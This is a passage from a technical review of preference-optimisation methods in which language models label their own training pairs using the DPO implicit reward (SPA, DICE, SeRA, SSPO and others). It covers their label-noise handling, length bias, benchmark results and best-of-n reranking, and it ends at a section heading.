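Unlike DICE, SPA keeps a fixed reference for labelling and updates only the reference used for training. Its labels therefore reflect everything the model has learned since supervised fine-tuning, including what it learned from the seed pairs. In the earlier example of answers P and Q, SPA would choose P where DICE chooses Q. In a second-round test, the fixed reference gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.08, compared with 13.73 when the previous model was the reference.

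SPA doesn't reuse the seed pairs after the initial training, whereas DICE can mix them into every round. SPA also needs less compute because it samples two answers per prompt instead of sixteen. Sampling, labelling and training took five to six hours per 10,000 prompts on four Nvidia A6000 GPUs. However, two random answers are often similar in quality, while the best and worst of sixteen usually differ more, so SPA's labels are more likely to depend on small differences in the implicit reward.

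### Smoothing the doubtful labels

Kim and colleagues expect some labels to be wrong, because the new prompts may differ from the seed prompts and because the labelling model has learned from few examples. They keep the doubtful pairs in the training set but make the model learn less from them. While training π_θ in round i, they compute its confidence in each label:

p_θ(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_{i−1}(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_{i−1}(y_l|x)]),

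where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. A pair counts as doubtful, written z = 1, if its confidence falls below a threshold τ, set so that the lowest 10% of pairs fall under it. They estimate τ from the 50 most recent pairs. All other pairs have z = 0. The loss for each pair is

−[(1 − αz) log p_θ(y_w preferred to y_l) + αz log p_θ(y_l preferred to y_w)], with α = 0.1.

For an ordinary pair, this is the DPO loss. For a doubtful pair, the target probability that y_w is better drops from 100% to 90%, a technique called label smoothing. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), an earlier method, cDPO, also softens DPO's labels, using the noise rate of the data. SPA softens the labels of only the 10% of pairs that look least reliable.

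The correction is mild. Training on an ordinary pair pushes up the implicit reward margin in proportion to 1 − p_θ, and training on a doubtful pair does so in proportion to 0.9 − p_θ. At p_θ = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 0.4, so the push from a doubtful pair is only a fifth weaker, and the model still learns the wrong preference from a wrong label. Since the change affects one pair in ten, it removes roughly 2% of the total training signal.

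The confidence also measures whether a label agrees with the other labels, rather than whether it is right. As in DICE, every pair starts a round at exactly 50%, so at first the pairs can't be ranked. This is presumably why Kim and colleagues turn on the smoothing only after 20% of the training steps. From then on, a pair has low confidence if training on the other pairs has moved the model against its label. The procedure can catch a label that conflicts with most of the others, but not a mistake that runs through the whole dataset. For example, if the implicit reward regularly favours long answers, the few pairs with a short winner are the most likely to look doubtful.

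### Separating the detector from the labeller

The model in training begins each round as a copy of the model that chose the labels, so the two probably share many errors. A detector with the labeller's blind spots will tend to approve the labeller's mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore take the confidence from a different model, one they construct without training it. They work with logits, the scores that a language model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. If h_θ holds the logits of the model in training and h_ref those of the reference model π_{i−1}, the detector has the logits

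h̃ = (1 + λ)h_θ − λh_ref.

The extrapolated logits equal h_θ + λ(h_θ − h_ref), which extends the round's changes so far by a further fraction λ. In successive rounds, λ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the detector adds almost no computation.

The formula follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, in which the optimal policy π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Weakening the penalty from β to β/(1 + λ) gives a policy proportional to π_ref · exp((1 + λ)r/β), or equivalently to π*^(1+λ) / π_ref^λ. Its logarithm is (1 + λ) log π* − λ log π_ref, plus a constant. With λ = 1/2, the detector therefore approximates a model trained with two-thirds of the penalty, which would have followed the preferences further. The match is only approximate because the equality holds for whole answers and a perfectly trained policy, while SPA applies it token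 by token to a policy still in training.

By the formula, the detector's log-ratio for an answer is 1 + λ times the trained model's, minus a correction at each token for rescaling the next-token probabilities to add up to 1. Multiplying every margin by the same number does not change which tenth of the pairs is lowest, so the detector can disagree with the trained model only because of the corrections. Each correction is zero where the trained and reference models agree and positive everywhere else, so a longer answer usually has more subtracted from its log-ratio.

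Suppose that at λ = 1/2 the decoupled detector subtracts 0.005 from an answer's score for each token. One pair has a margin of 1.0, with a winner of 300 tokens and a loser of 150. A second pair has a margin of 0.8 and two answers of equal length. Under the trained model, the second pair is the more doubtful one. The detector changes the first margin to 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and the second to 1.2, so the first pair becomes the more doubtful one. In practice the detector may work partly as a weak length penalty.

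### Results with 2,000 labels

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Mistral 7B. The row for DPO on all labels is Kim and colleagues' rerun of the recipe behind Zephyr-7B-beta. It starts from the same fine-tuned model as SPA and uses a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The published Zephyr-7B-beta scored a little higher, with a length-controlled win rate of 13.2% and a raw win rate of 11%.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
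|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0 | 7.58 | 4.72 | 901 |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 2,000 | 9.03 | 7.68 | 1,802 |
| DPO on all labels | about 60,000 | 11.75 | 10.03 | 1,552 |
| Prompted judge, three rounds | 2,000 | 9.28 | 9.18 | 1,711 |
| SPA, three rounds | 2,000 | 15.39 | 21.13 | 2,884 |

SPA's length-controlled win rate was 3.64 points higher than that of DPO trained on the full dataset, and its raw win rate was twice as high. The paper's headline gain of 16.4 points is the increase in raw win rate over the supervised fine-tuned model. Over DPO trained on the same seed pairs, the length-controlled gain is 6.36 points.

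These results don't show that 2,000 labels are worth as much as 60,000, because the model trained on all the labels had one round of training, on answers from other models, while SPA had three rounds on fresh answers of its own. Sun and colleagues found that fresh answers alone bring large gains when a good labeller is available. As a rough comparison, DICE started from a Zephyr model trained on all of UltraFeedback and reached 20.71 in two rounds, while SPA scored between 15 and 17 after two and three rounds on the same base model. The two methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the seed set, but the additional labels probably still matter.

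The prompted judge hardly improved on DPO with the seed pairs. It was a fairer comparison than the judge in the DICE experiments, because Kim and colleagues trained it to compare answers. They rewrote the 2,000 seed pairs as multiple-choice questions, each with a prompt, two answers and the letter of the better one, and fine-tuned a copy of the starting model on them. During labelling, the judge picked the letter to which it assigned the higher probability. The judge and the implicit reward therefore learned from the same labels, but the implicit reward scored about 5 points higher (14.41 against 9.28), even without the noise handling. Rebuilding the judge each round from the latest model only raised its score after two rounds from 9.49 to 9.74.

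Small models may be poor judges. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) proposes using the model's internal activations to spread a few labels. It reports that self-labelling by a prompted judge falls to chance for small models on subjective datasets. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about judges built from much larger models. SPA also scored higher than the external reward model PairRM (11.87), which was trained on about 500,000 pairs.

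### What the noise handling adds

Kim and colleagues reran SPA without the smoothing, and then with the smoothing but without the decoupled detector.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 1,802 | 6.81 |
| Labelling loop only | 14.41 | 19.91 | 3,204 | 6.86 |
| Loop and smoothing | 14.70 | 19.94 | 3,043 | 7.09 |
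| Loop, smoothing and decoupled detector | 15.39 | 21.13 | 2,884 | 6.94 |

The labelling loop accounts for 5.38 of the 6.36 points that SPA gains over DPO, and the noise handling for the remaining 0.98. Kim and colleagues call the noise handling crucial, but these numbers don't seem to support that. A one-point difference is also about the size of the unexplained variation in their own results. For SPA after two rounds, they report a length-controlled win rate of 16.23 in one comparison and 15.46 in another. An effect this small is about what one would expect from a change that removes 2% of the training signal.

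On MT-Bench, the loop alone raised the score by 0.05, and the decoupled detector lowered it by 0.15. With 80 questions, neither change means much, but the scores give no reason to use the detector. The detector also shortened the answers by 159 characters, which would be expected if it mostly added doubt to pairs in which the preferred answer was long.

### Smaller seeds, other models and no seed at all

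Kim and colleagues also applied SPA to the smaller Phi-2. After DPO on the seed pairs, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 7.02 and a raw win rate of 5.67. One round of SPA raised these to 9.10 and 9.43. Later rounds brought no clear improvement, which the researchers attribute to the model's size.

Independent runs suggest that SPA's advantage depends heavily on the model it starts from. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied SPA to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. On Mistral, SPA scored 18.2 with 611 pairs and 19.1 with 6,113, against 17.0 and 18.0 for DPO on the same pairs. On Llama 3, SPA scored 13.4 and 14.5, against 12.1 and 13.0 for DPO. Ten times as many labels therefore added about one point, and SPA led DPO by 1.1 to 1.5 points, far less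 than the 6.36 that Kim and colleagues measured.

Both of these models had already been through their developers' instruction training, which leaves less for SPA to add. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and ran SPA for two rounds. Their Llama 3 results look weak because Meta's unmodified Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 22.92 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, higher than any version they trained. Unless their evaluation settings differ from the leaderboard's, every method they compared made the model worse.

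Kim and colleagues also tried SPA with no seed labels. They substituted Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 for π₀ and the base Mistral model for π_init. The implicit reward of an answer then measured how much more likely instruction training had made it. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%, the raw win rate from 6.31% to 9.79% and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12. Average length grew only from 1,077 to 1,461 characters.

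This experiment needs no preference pairs, but it still relies on human guidance, because instruction training teaches a model which kinds of answers people want. DPO's derivation doesn't cover this case, because the instruct model wasn't trained with DPO against the base model. Even so, the log-ratio seems to contain some information about quality. The gain was 1.45 points, compared with 6.36 in the main experiment, which suggests that a few thousand explicit preferences contain much more of this information, although the two experiments started from different models.

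### Longer answers, coding and mathematics

SPA's answers grew from 901 to 2,884 characters, even though Kim and colleagues tried to limit this growth by capping answers in the training pairs at 300 tokens, which they estimated at about 900 characters. The cap doesn't stop the longer answer in a pair from winning more often. A model that learns to prefer longer answers from pairs of 200 to 300 tokens can apply the same preference at 700 tokens.

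Kim and colleagues also tested a penalty per character, as in DICE, with a strength between 0.001 and 0.01. After two rounds, it cut the average length from 2,749 to 2,448 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23 to 14.46. This lost about a quarter of SPA's 7.20-point gain over DPO, though they say it largely preserves the gains. In DICE, a similar penalty raised the score by more than 5 points. One likely reason for the difference is that DICE can choose a new winner from sixteen answers, whereas SPA has only two and can only keep or reverse their label.

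The gains also vary by type of question. On MT-Bench, SPA barely changed the coding score and lowered the mathematics score. Kim and colleagues note that other alignment work shows the same pattern, and suggest that these subjects may need different training or prompting. Extra length and detail can make an answer to an open-ended question look better to a judge, but they don't correct a wrong calculation.

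Kim and colleagues note on their conference poster that SPA has a large length bias, may have other biases, and is vulnerable to accumulating errors. They propose stronger regularisation and co-teaching, in which two models each select training examples for the other. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which aims to reduce such biases, uses SPA's labelling loop because a suitable external reward model was hard to choose.

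### Labelling answers that already exist

Lee and colleagues proposed semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO) to avoid repeated rounds altogether. SSPO generates no new answers. It combines a small set of labelled pairs with a large set of single answers that have no rival, such as the examples that developers collect for supervised fine-tuning. The model itself decides during training whether each single answer counts as good or bad. Training takes one stage:

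1. Score every answer in the current batch by β/|y| · log π_θ(y|x), the average log-probability per token times a constant.
2. Estimate the distributions of scores among the labelled winners and among the labelled losers.
3. Find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers, and average it with the thresholds from earlier batches.
4. Treat each single answer above the threshold as a winner and each one below it as a loser.
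5. Update the model on the labelled pairs and on the newly labelled single answers together.

The weight of the labelled pairs starts at 100% and decays to their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers. The model therefore learns almost entirely from trusted labels early on and mostly from its own guesses later.

For Mistral, SSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7 with 611 pairs and 30.0 with 6,113, about 8 and 11 points above SPA. For Llama 3, its win rates were 14.8 and 20.7. SSRM, which trains a separate reward model on its own labels, matched SSPO on Llama 3 with 611 pairs, scoring 14.9. On MT-Bench, SSPO and SPA scored about the same for Mistral, with SSPO at 7.7 for both sizes and SPA at 7.7 and 7.8.

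Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. If the mean scores of winners and losers are far enough apart, then with high probability some threshold separates all the winners from all the losers. For 611 pairs with equal spread in both groups, a 95% guarantee requires a very large gap, with the means about nine standard deviations apart. Their own plots show the two distributions overlapping heavily early in training, and they present the theorem only as a conceptual foundation.

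A more basic difficulty is that the SSPO score has no reference model and compares answers to different prompts against a single threshold. An ordinary reply to a prompt with predictable answers can therefore score above an excellent reply to a prompt with less predictable ones.

Part of SSPO's gain may come from the additional text itself. The single answers came from UltraChat, and Lee and colleagues show a case in which this helped. When asked how to sew a button on a shirt, a model trained with a rival method wrote two vague sentences, while the SSPO model gave numbered steps like those in a matching UltraChat answer. DPO never saw these answers during preference training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from good pseudo-labels and how much from good examples to imitate. In a toy experiment, Lee and colleagues reversed half of the labels, which leaves no information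 about the true preference. SSPO still classified 75.7% of test pairs correctly after training on ten pairs. That accuracy must have come from something other than those labels, perhaps the validation data they used to select the best model.

SPA uses its trusted labels to train the first model, and SSPO uses them to set a threshold. *DeDPO* uses them to estimate the error in the model's own labels. It trains an image generator on all pairs with the model's labels and adds a correction to the loss. The correction is the loss with human labels minus the loss with the model's labels, both computed on the human-labelled pairs. If those pairs are a random sample, the correction cancels the average error of the model's labels, however bad they are. This method could address the length bias that SPA's smoothing misses, because it compares the model's labels with human labels instead of with one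 another.

The correction is equivalent to changing the training target of each human-labelled pair. With 1,000 labelled pairs and 9,000 unlabelled ones, each human label has a weight of 10. If the model gives an image a 40% chance of being the better one and the annotator prefers it, the target becomes 0.4 + 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6.4. A few disagreements can therefore have a large effect on training, and the estimate is noisy when the labelled set is small. DeDPO can also drop self-labelled pairs whose predicted probability is close to 50%, whereas SPA would keep them with softer labels.

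*DeDPO* reports image quality that matches and sometimes exceeds that of models trained on fully human-labelled data. DeDPO's guarantee of fast learning requires the labelling model to have trained on different data from the pairs used in the correction, which is an obstacle for a language model that bootstraps from its implicit reward. SPA's labeller has trained on all 2,000 seed pairs, so it fits them better than new ones, and comparing its labels with the human labels on those pairs would understate its errors. Developers would have to hold back some of the 2,000 pairs and start the loop from a weaker model.

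## Can the implicit reward choose training pairs and the best of several answers?

DICE uses only the sign of the implicit reward margin, and SPA softens the labels of only a tenth of its pairs. The size of the margin also shows how clearly the model separates two answers. *SeRA* (Self-Reviewing and Alignment; Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this size to choose training pairs. It discards the seed pairs with the smallest margins and replaces them with pairs that the model wrote and labelled itself.

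### How SeRA builds a training set

SeRA ranks the seed pairs by their implicit reward margin, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. It leaves out the factor β because β doesn't change the order. The dataset determines which answer is the winner, so the margin is negative whenever the loser has the higher implicit reward. Unlike single implicit rewards, margins are comparable across prompts.

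Let N be the number of seed pairs. SeRA runs for three rounds of one pass each:

1. In round 1, run DPO on all N seed pairs with the supervised fine-tuned model π₀ as the reference. The result is π₁.
2. In each later round, compute the margin of every seed pair and keep the 0.7N pairs with the largest margins.
3. Sample four answers to each prompt from the latest model, and pair the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest.
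4. Keep the 0.3N new pairs with the largest margins.
5. Run DPO on the combined set of N pairs, with the latest model as both the starting point and the reference.

Ko and colleagues chose the 70/30 split on a validation set. They apply no length penalty, so step 4 probably favours pairs with a long winner and a short loser, the bias that DICE's penalty removes.

### Blending the rewards of two rounds

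A model that keeps choosing its own training pairs can reinforce its own faults. To dampen this, Ko and colleagues score answers from round 3 onwards with a weighted average of the last two rounds' changes:

r_t(x, y) = (1 − γ) log [π_{t−1}(y|x) / π_{t−2}(y|x)] + γ log [π_{t−2}(y|x) / π_{t−3}(y|x)], with γ = 0.3.

Round 2 has only one earlier change in the model to measure, so its score is log [π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. In a three-round run, the blend therefore affects only round 3, where the score is 0.7 log π₂ − 0.4 log π₁ − 0.3 log π₀.

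At γ = 0, the blend uses DICE's moving reference. At γ = 0.5, the π₁ terms cancel and leave half of log (π₂/π₀), which ranks answers exactly as SPA's fixed reference does. SeRA sets γ between these two values. In the earlier example, DICE prefers answer Q and SPA prefers answer P, while the blend at γ = 0.3 gives both answers 5.6.

Ko and colleagues found that values of γ from 0.1 to 0.5 worked better than 0.7 or 0.9. But blending at γ = 0.3 hardly changes the selection. The sets chosen with γ = 0 and γ = 0.3 have a Jaccard similarity (shared pairs divided by distinct pairs across both sets) of 0.94, so about 97% of the chosen pairs are the same.

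### Results on three models

Ko and colleagues tested SeRA on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), all fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Claude 3 judged the answers, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives win rates against the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model on the AlpacaEval questions and UltraFeedback's test prompts, and against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. "Repeated DPO" is their iterative DPO baseline, which updates the reference model between rounds but adds no self-labelled pairs. "SeRA, 2N new pairs" keeps the same 0.7N seed pairs and adds 2N new ones.

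| Model | Method | AlpacaEval, against SFT | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 Turbo | UltraFeedback, against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | DPO | 55.1 | 2.9 | 59.8 |
| | Repeated DPO | 64.5 | 3.2 | 64.4 |
| | SeRA | 74.2 | 5.1 | 73.1 |
| | SeRA, 2N new pairs | 70.0 | 6.1 | 79.5 |
| Pythia | DPO | 53.0 | 2.9 | 57.5 |
| | Repeated DPO | 63.2 | 3.0 | 65.9 |
| | SeRA | 70.7 | 6.0 | 71.7 |
| | SeRA, 2N new pairs | 77.4 | 7.7 | 76.6 |
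| Mistral | DPO | 71.4 | 17.5 | 65.6 |
| | Repeated DPO | 89.0 | 19.7 | 81.8 |
| | SeRA | 86.9 | 19.5 | 84.4 |
| | SeRA, 2N new pairs | 92.7 | 27.3 | 90.6 |

On AlpacaEval, with the same number of training pairs, SeRA beat repeated DPO by 7 to 10 points for the two small models but made almost no difference for Mistral. Mistral gained clearly only with 2N new pairs, which meant training on 2.7 times as much data per round as the baseline. Ko and colleagues conclude that self-labelled pairs help stronger models more. The table fits this conclusion, although the extra training steps may account for part of Mistral's gain.

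These win rates aren't corrected for length, so they can't be compared with the length-controlled scores of DICE and SPA. The judge was told to disregard length, but such instructions only weakly protect against length bias.

SeRA also works with other losses that contain the margin, but its gains vary. With IPO, it raised TinyLlama's win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval from 56.5% to 69.3% over repeated training. With the hinge loss SLiC-HF, the win rate rose only from 70.6% to 70.8%. Ko and colleagues write that SeRA helps IPO less than the other losses because IPO already resists over-optimisation, but on this benchmark TinyLlama gained the most with IPO.

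On two further datasets, TinyLlama scored higher when SeRA only filtered the seed pairs than with repeated DPO, and higher still when SeRA also added new pairs. The scores were 63.0, 65.4 and 66.1 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 59.6, 61.0 and 62.7 on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. SeRA also scored slightly higher on both than training on labels from an external reward model.

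Selecting data with the implicit reward adds a modest amount of computing time. On four A100 processors, scoring the seed pairs, generating answers and scoring those answers took 1.18 hours for TinyLlama, compared with 3.27 hours of training. A prompted judge would have been of little use at this size, since TinyLlama's replies to the grading prompt contained no usable grade. Mistral could grade, but it once gave 10 points on a five-point scale. Its judging took 54.6 hours, compared with 4.3 for the implicit reward, and the pairs it chose overlapped less with Claude 3's choices (62% against 74%).

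### Training on reversed labels

If small margins indicate wrong labels, the filter should help most when many labels are wrong. Ko and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a random 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and retrained TinyLlama. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval. rDPO is a version of DPO whose loss corrects for random label errors.

| Method | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
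|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1 | 50.2 | 48.6 |
| Repeated DPO | 64.5 | 57.0 | 47.8 |
| rDPO | – | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| IPO | 54.1 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| SeRA | 74.2 | 71.2 | 66.1 |

With 40% of the labels reversed, SeRA's win rate was 8 points lower than with the original labels, while repeated DPO's was nearly 17 points lower and no better than the SFT model's. Ko and colleagues take the widening gap as a sign that the filter removes the reversed pairs. They infer this from win rates and don't count how many of the discarded pairs had reversed labels. At 40%, even if all 0.3N pairs a filter discarded were reversed, 0.1N reversed pairs would remain, or one in seven of those it kept.

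IPO scored 54.1 on the original labels and 67.6 after a fifth of them had been corrupted. Wrong labels can hardly have improved training by 13 points, so either the settings must have differed between the two experiments or results must vary a great deal from run to run. Either explanation makes comparisons between the table's columns less reliable, including the one that shows SeRA's small loss at 20%.

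Randomly reversed labels are also the easiest errors for this filter to find, because each one contradicts thousands of similar pairs with correct labels. Like SPA's smoothing, the filter can't catch a mistake repeated throughout the dataset.

### Noise or hard examples?

A low margin alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong, the two answers are about equally good, or the label is right but the model has not yet learned why.

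Ko and colleagues justify the filter by citing research showing that neural networks tend to learn the dominant patterns in their data first and memorise exceptions later. After a single pass, the pairs with low margins are therefore mostly exceptions, which include both mislabelled pairs and correct but difficult ones. Suppose a medical question has a short, accurate answer as its winner and a long, fluent, mistaken one as its loser. A model that has learned to favour length gives this pair a negative margin, so the filter discards an example that could have corrected the bias.

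SeRA's filter drops the pairs from which ordinary DPO would learn most. With β = 0.2, the value used for TinyLlama, a pair with a margin of −10 has a 12% predicted probability of being labelled correctly. If training continued against the same reference, DPO would weight that pair's update by 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a pair with a margin of +10. SeRA then resets the reference, as DICE does, and the next round strengthens preferences that the model already has.

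To support the filter, Ko and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a trained preference model. DPO treats every label as certain, and the bound gets tighter when the true preferences in the training pairs are close to certain. However, the filter selects pairs by the model's own confidence, which may be misplaced. The bound also assumes that the training pairs are a random sample, which filtered pairs are not.

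The more direct evidence comes from correlations on TinyLlama. Ko and colleagues trained the model on different shares of the seed pairs, then measured the proportion (R²) of the variation in the winning answers' implicit rewards that was explained by GPT-4's scores and, separately, by answer length.

| Share of pairs kept | R² with GPT-4 score | R² with length |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
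| 70% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Filtering weakened the link between implicit reward and answer length but left the link to quality unchanged. An R² of 0.08 is a correlation of about 0.28, so the implicit reward only weakly predicts an answer's GPT-4 score, with or without the filter. Using a smaller share of pairs also means fewer training steps, and Ko and colleagues note that the link to length grows with both the share of pairs and the number of steps. Some of the improvement could come from stopping earlier.

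Other ways of selecting pairs did worse at limiting the correlation with length. Keeping pairs with a wide gap in GPT-4's scores raised R² to 0.16, and selecting them by log-probability under the reference model raised it to 0.57. GPT-4 produced the labels, so its score gap should have been a strong filter if the only benefit of selection were removing ambiguous labels. But selecting by implicit reward margin gave higher win rates in Ko and colleagues' comparisons.

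TinyLlama, Pythia and Mistral, which differ in size, also largely discard the same pairs. The sets they chose had Jaccard similarities of at least 0.83, compared with about 0.54 for two random 70% subsets. The margin therefore seems to reflect the pairs themselves more than anything specific to one model. New human judgments would be needed to tell whether the discarded pairs are mislabelled or merely hard.

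### How many self-labelled pairs?

Ko and colleagues varied the mix of seed and new pairs while holding the total at N. Mixtures with 30% to 70% new pairs did best on UltraFeedback's test prompts. Training only on the new, self-generated pairs did worse than training only on the filtered seed pairs, which they attribute to losing information found only in the seed data. DICE's experiments with Llama 3 showed almost no such loss, but Llama 3 is a much stronger model than TinyLlama.

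The loss may also be because the filter removes nothing at this point. SeRA's algorithm creates one new pair per prompt, N in total, so keeping N pairs means keeping all of them, including those where the model could hardly separate its best answer from its worst.

With the seed pairs fixed at 0.7N, adding new pairs kept improving the win rate up to 2N, but at 3N it dipped slightly. Ko and colleagues suggest that the model's own bias or a lack of variety in the generated data caused the drop. Four answers give six possible pairs per prompt, so if the larger sets came from the same four answers, 3N would be half of all possible pairs. Each answer would then appear in several pairs, and many of the margins would be small.

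### Choosing pairs for an annotator

Developers who can pay for new labels can use the same margins to choose which pairs to send for labelling, but the best choice is then the opposite one. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and then sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. For each prompt they selected the pair with the smallest margin, the one with the largest, or a random pair, and the reward model PairRM labelled it in place of a human annotator.

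On AlpacaEval 2, training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best model and training on those with the largest gave the worst, with random pairs in between. The same order held when one random pair was drawn for each prompt and the selection was made among prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to a training set of 15,000 others lowered the win rate. Over three rounds with 5,000 labels each, random selection improved the model for one or two rounds and then made it worse, while choosing the smallest margins raised the score in every round.

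This follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If the model gives the first answer a probability p of winning, a label's information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the margin is zero (p = 0.5) and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A label on a pair that the model already separates clearly mostly confirms its prediction.

The same experiment shows why a model shouldn't label these pairs itself. When Yang and colleagues picked the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, the implicit reward agreed with PairRM on 55.0% of pairs, barely above chance. When they picked the largest margin, agreement rose to 63.1%. Small-margin pairs are therefore useful when a reliable source supplies the labels, but large-margin pairs are safer when the model does the labeling. The existing labels that SeRA filters fall between these two cases, and how much to discard depends on how much developers trust them.

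However, PairRM is an unusually convenient annotator because it always gives the same label for the same pair, while people take longer and disagree more when two answers are nearly equal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated all labels as equally costly. They say that earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues instead selected pairs with large margins, for training that starts from a base model with very few labels, where large margins change the weights most.

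Another experiment varied how the 30,000 prompts were divided among the three rounds. Using half in the first round, a third in the second and a sixth in the last gave a win rate of 13.5 with GPT-4 as the judge. An even split gave 13.1, and the reverse order gave 12.1. Later rounds train on answers that the earlier models wrote, so early labels also improve the later data.

#### Criteria that ignore the size of the margin

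The margin rule has a blind spot at the start. Before any preference training, the model and its reference are identical, every margin is zero, and no pair looks more useful than another. Han and colleagues address this case. They take the gradient g of a pair's margin with respect to the model's parameters, which describes the direction in which a label on that pair would move the model. For a rule D that selects pairs, they average these gradients into a matrix Σ_D = E[g gᵀ]. They then prove that, with n labels and under regularity conditions, the shortfall of the DPO-trained model from the best possible one is at most

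(C/n) · tr(I Σ_D†),

where C is a constant, † marks a generalised inverse, and the matrix I measures how strongly each direction changes the model's output. A lower bound of the same form shows that no other estimator can do better by more than a constant factor.

Suppose two directions matter equally and each pair gives information about only one of them. If a share s of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is 1/s + 1/(1 − s). This is 4 for an even split and 11.1 for a 90/10 split, so the uneven set needs almost three times as many labels for the same guarantee. A criterion based on the size of each margin would not detect this imbalance, because it scores each pair without considering which directions the other pairs cover.

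Han and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-2-large on film reviews, using 175 labels, and with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's preference data, using 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs. It beat arbitrary selection in both cases. In the Pythia test, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of the model trained on the rule's selections at every sampling temperature tested. These language-model experiments didn't include margin-based selection, so they can't show which of the two criteria works better.

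In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write four answers to each of 16,800 prompts. GPT graded about 1,700 of them, and a separate judge model trained on those grades labelled the rest for DPO. Choosing the graded answers for diversity raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of 3.15 by 1.24 or 1.33 points, depending on the variant. Choosing them at random raised it by 1.18, a negligible difference given the spread of about 0.5 between runs. Using the grades to train a judge mattered much more in this experiment than choosing which answers to grade, since training directly on the graded answers, without a judge, gained less than 0.1 points.

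### Reranking answers at request time

The implicit reward can also score answers in best-of-n, where the system samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Since β scales all the scores equally, the system can rank the answers by log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

As in labelling, scoring a candidate takes two forward passes, one per model. If the trained model also wrote the candidates, it already computed its own probabilities during sampling, so only the reference model's pass is extra. Generation usually takes longer than scoring. Sixteen answers of 300 tokens require 4,800 generated tokens, and each answer is written one token at a time, while a scoring pass processes all of an answer's tokens at once.

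#### How far best-of-n moves a model

Reranking can only return an answer that the model wrote, which limits how far the returned answers can stray from the model's own distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds the KL divergence between the distribution of returned answers and that of the base model, which wrote the candidates.

Let v be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single sample, v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the density n·v^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The divergence is then at most

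∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 3.86 for 128. Doubling n adds at most about 0.7, and no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. The bound holds for any reward, so selecting with a bad reward can't move the system far from the base model, though it can still return the worst of the n answers every time.

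The effect of reranking also depends on which model generates the candidates. The optimal policy already multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so reranking the reference model's answers mostly approximates the trained model while using many times the compute. Reranking the trained model's own answers applies the same reward a second time and moves them further in the direction of training, much as SPA's extrapolated detector does. This helps where DPO stopped too early but makes answers worse where the reward is wrong.

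#### Scoring unfinished answers

The log-ratio can also score an answer before it is complete. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that the ratio for the first part of an answer, z, summarises the rewards of all its possible endings:

β log [π_θ(z|x) / π_ref(z|x)] = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

where y runs over complete answers that the reference model might write after z. The equation holds because weighting each ending's ratio by its reference probability leaves the trained model's probabilities for the endings, and these add up to 1.

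The result is a soft average that leans towards the best endings. If z is equally likely to lead to an ending worth 0 or one worth 0.2, and β is 0.05, the score is 0.17, compared with a plain average of 0.10. A large β brings the score close to the average, and a small one brings it close to the maximum. The difference between the scores before and after a step therefore serves as a reward for that step, without any step labels.

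#### Measured results

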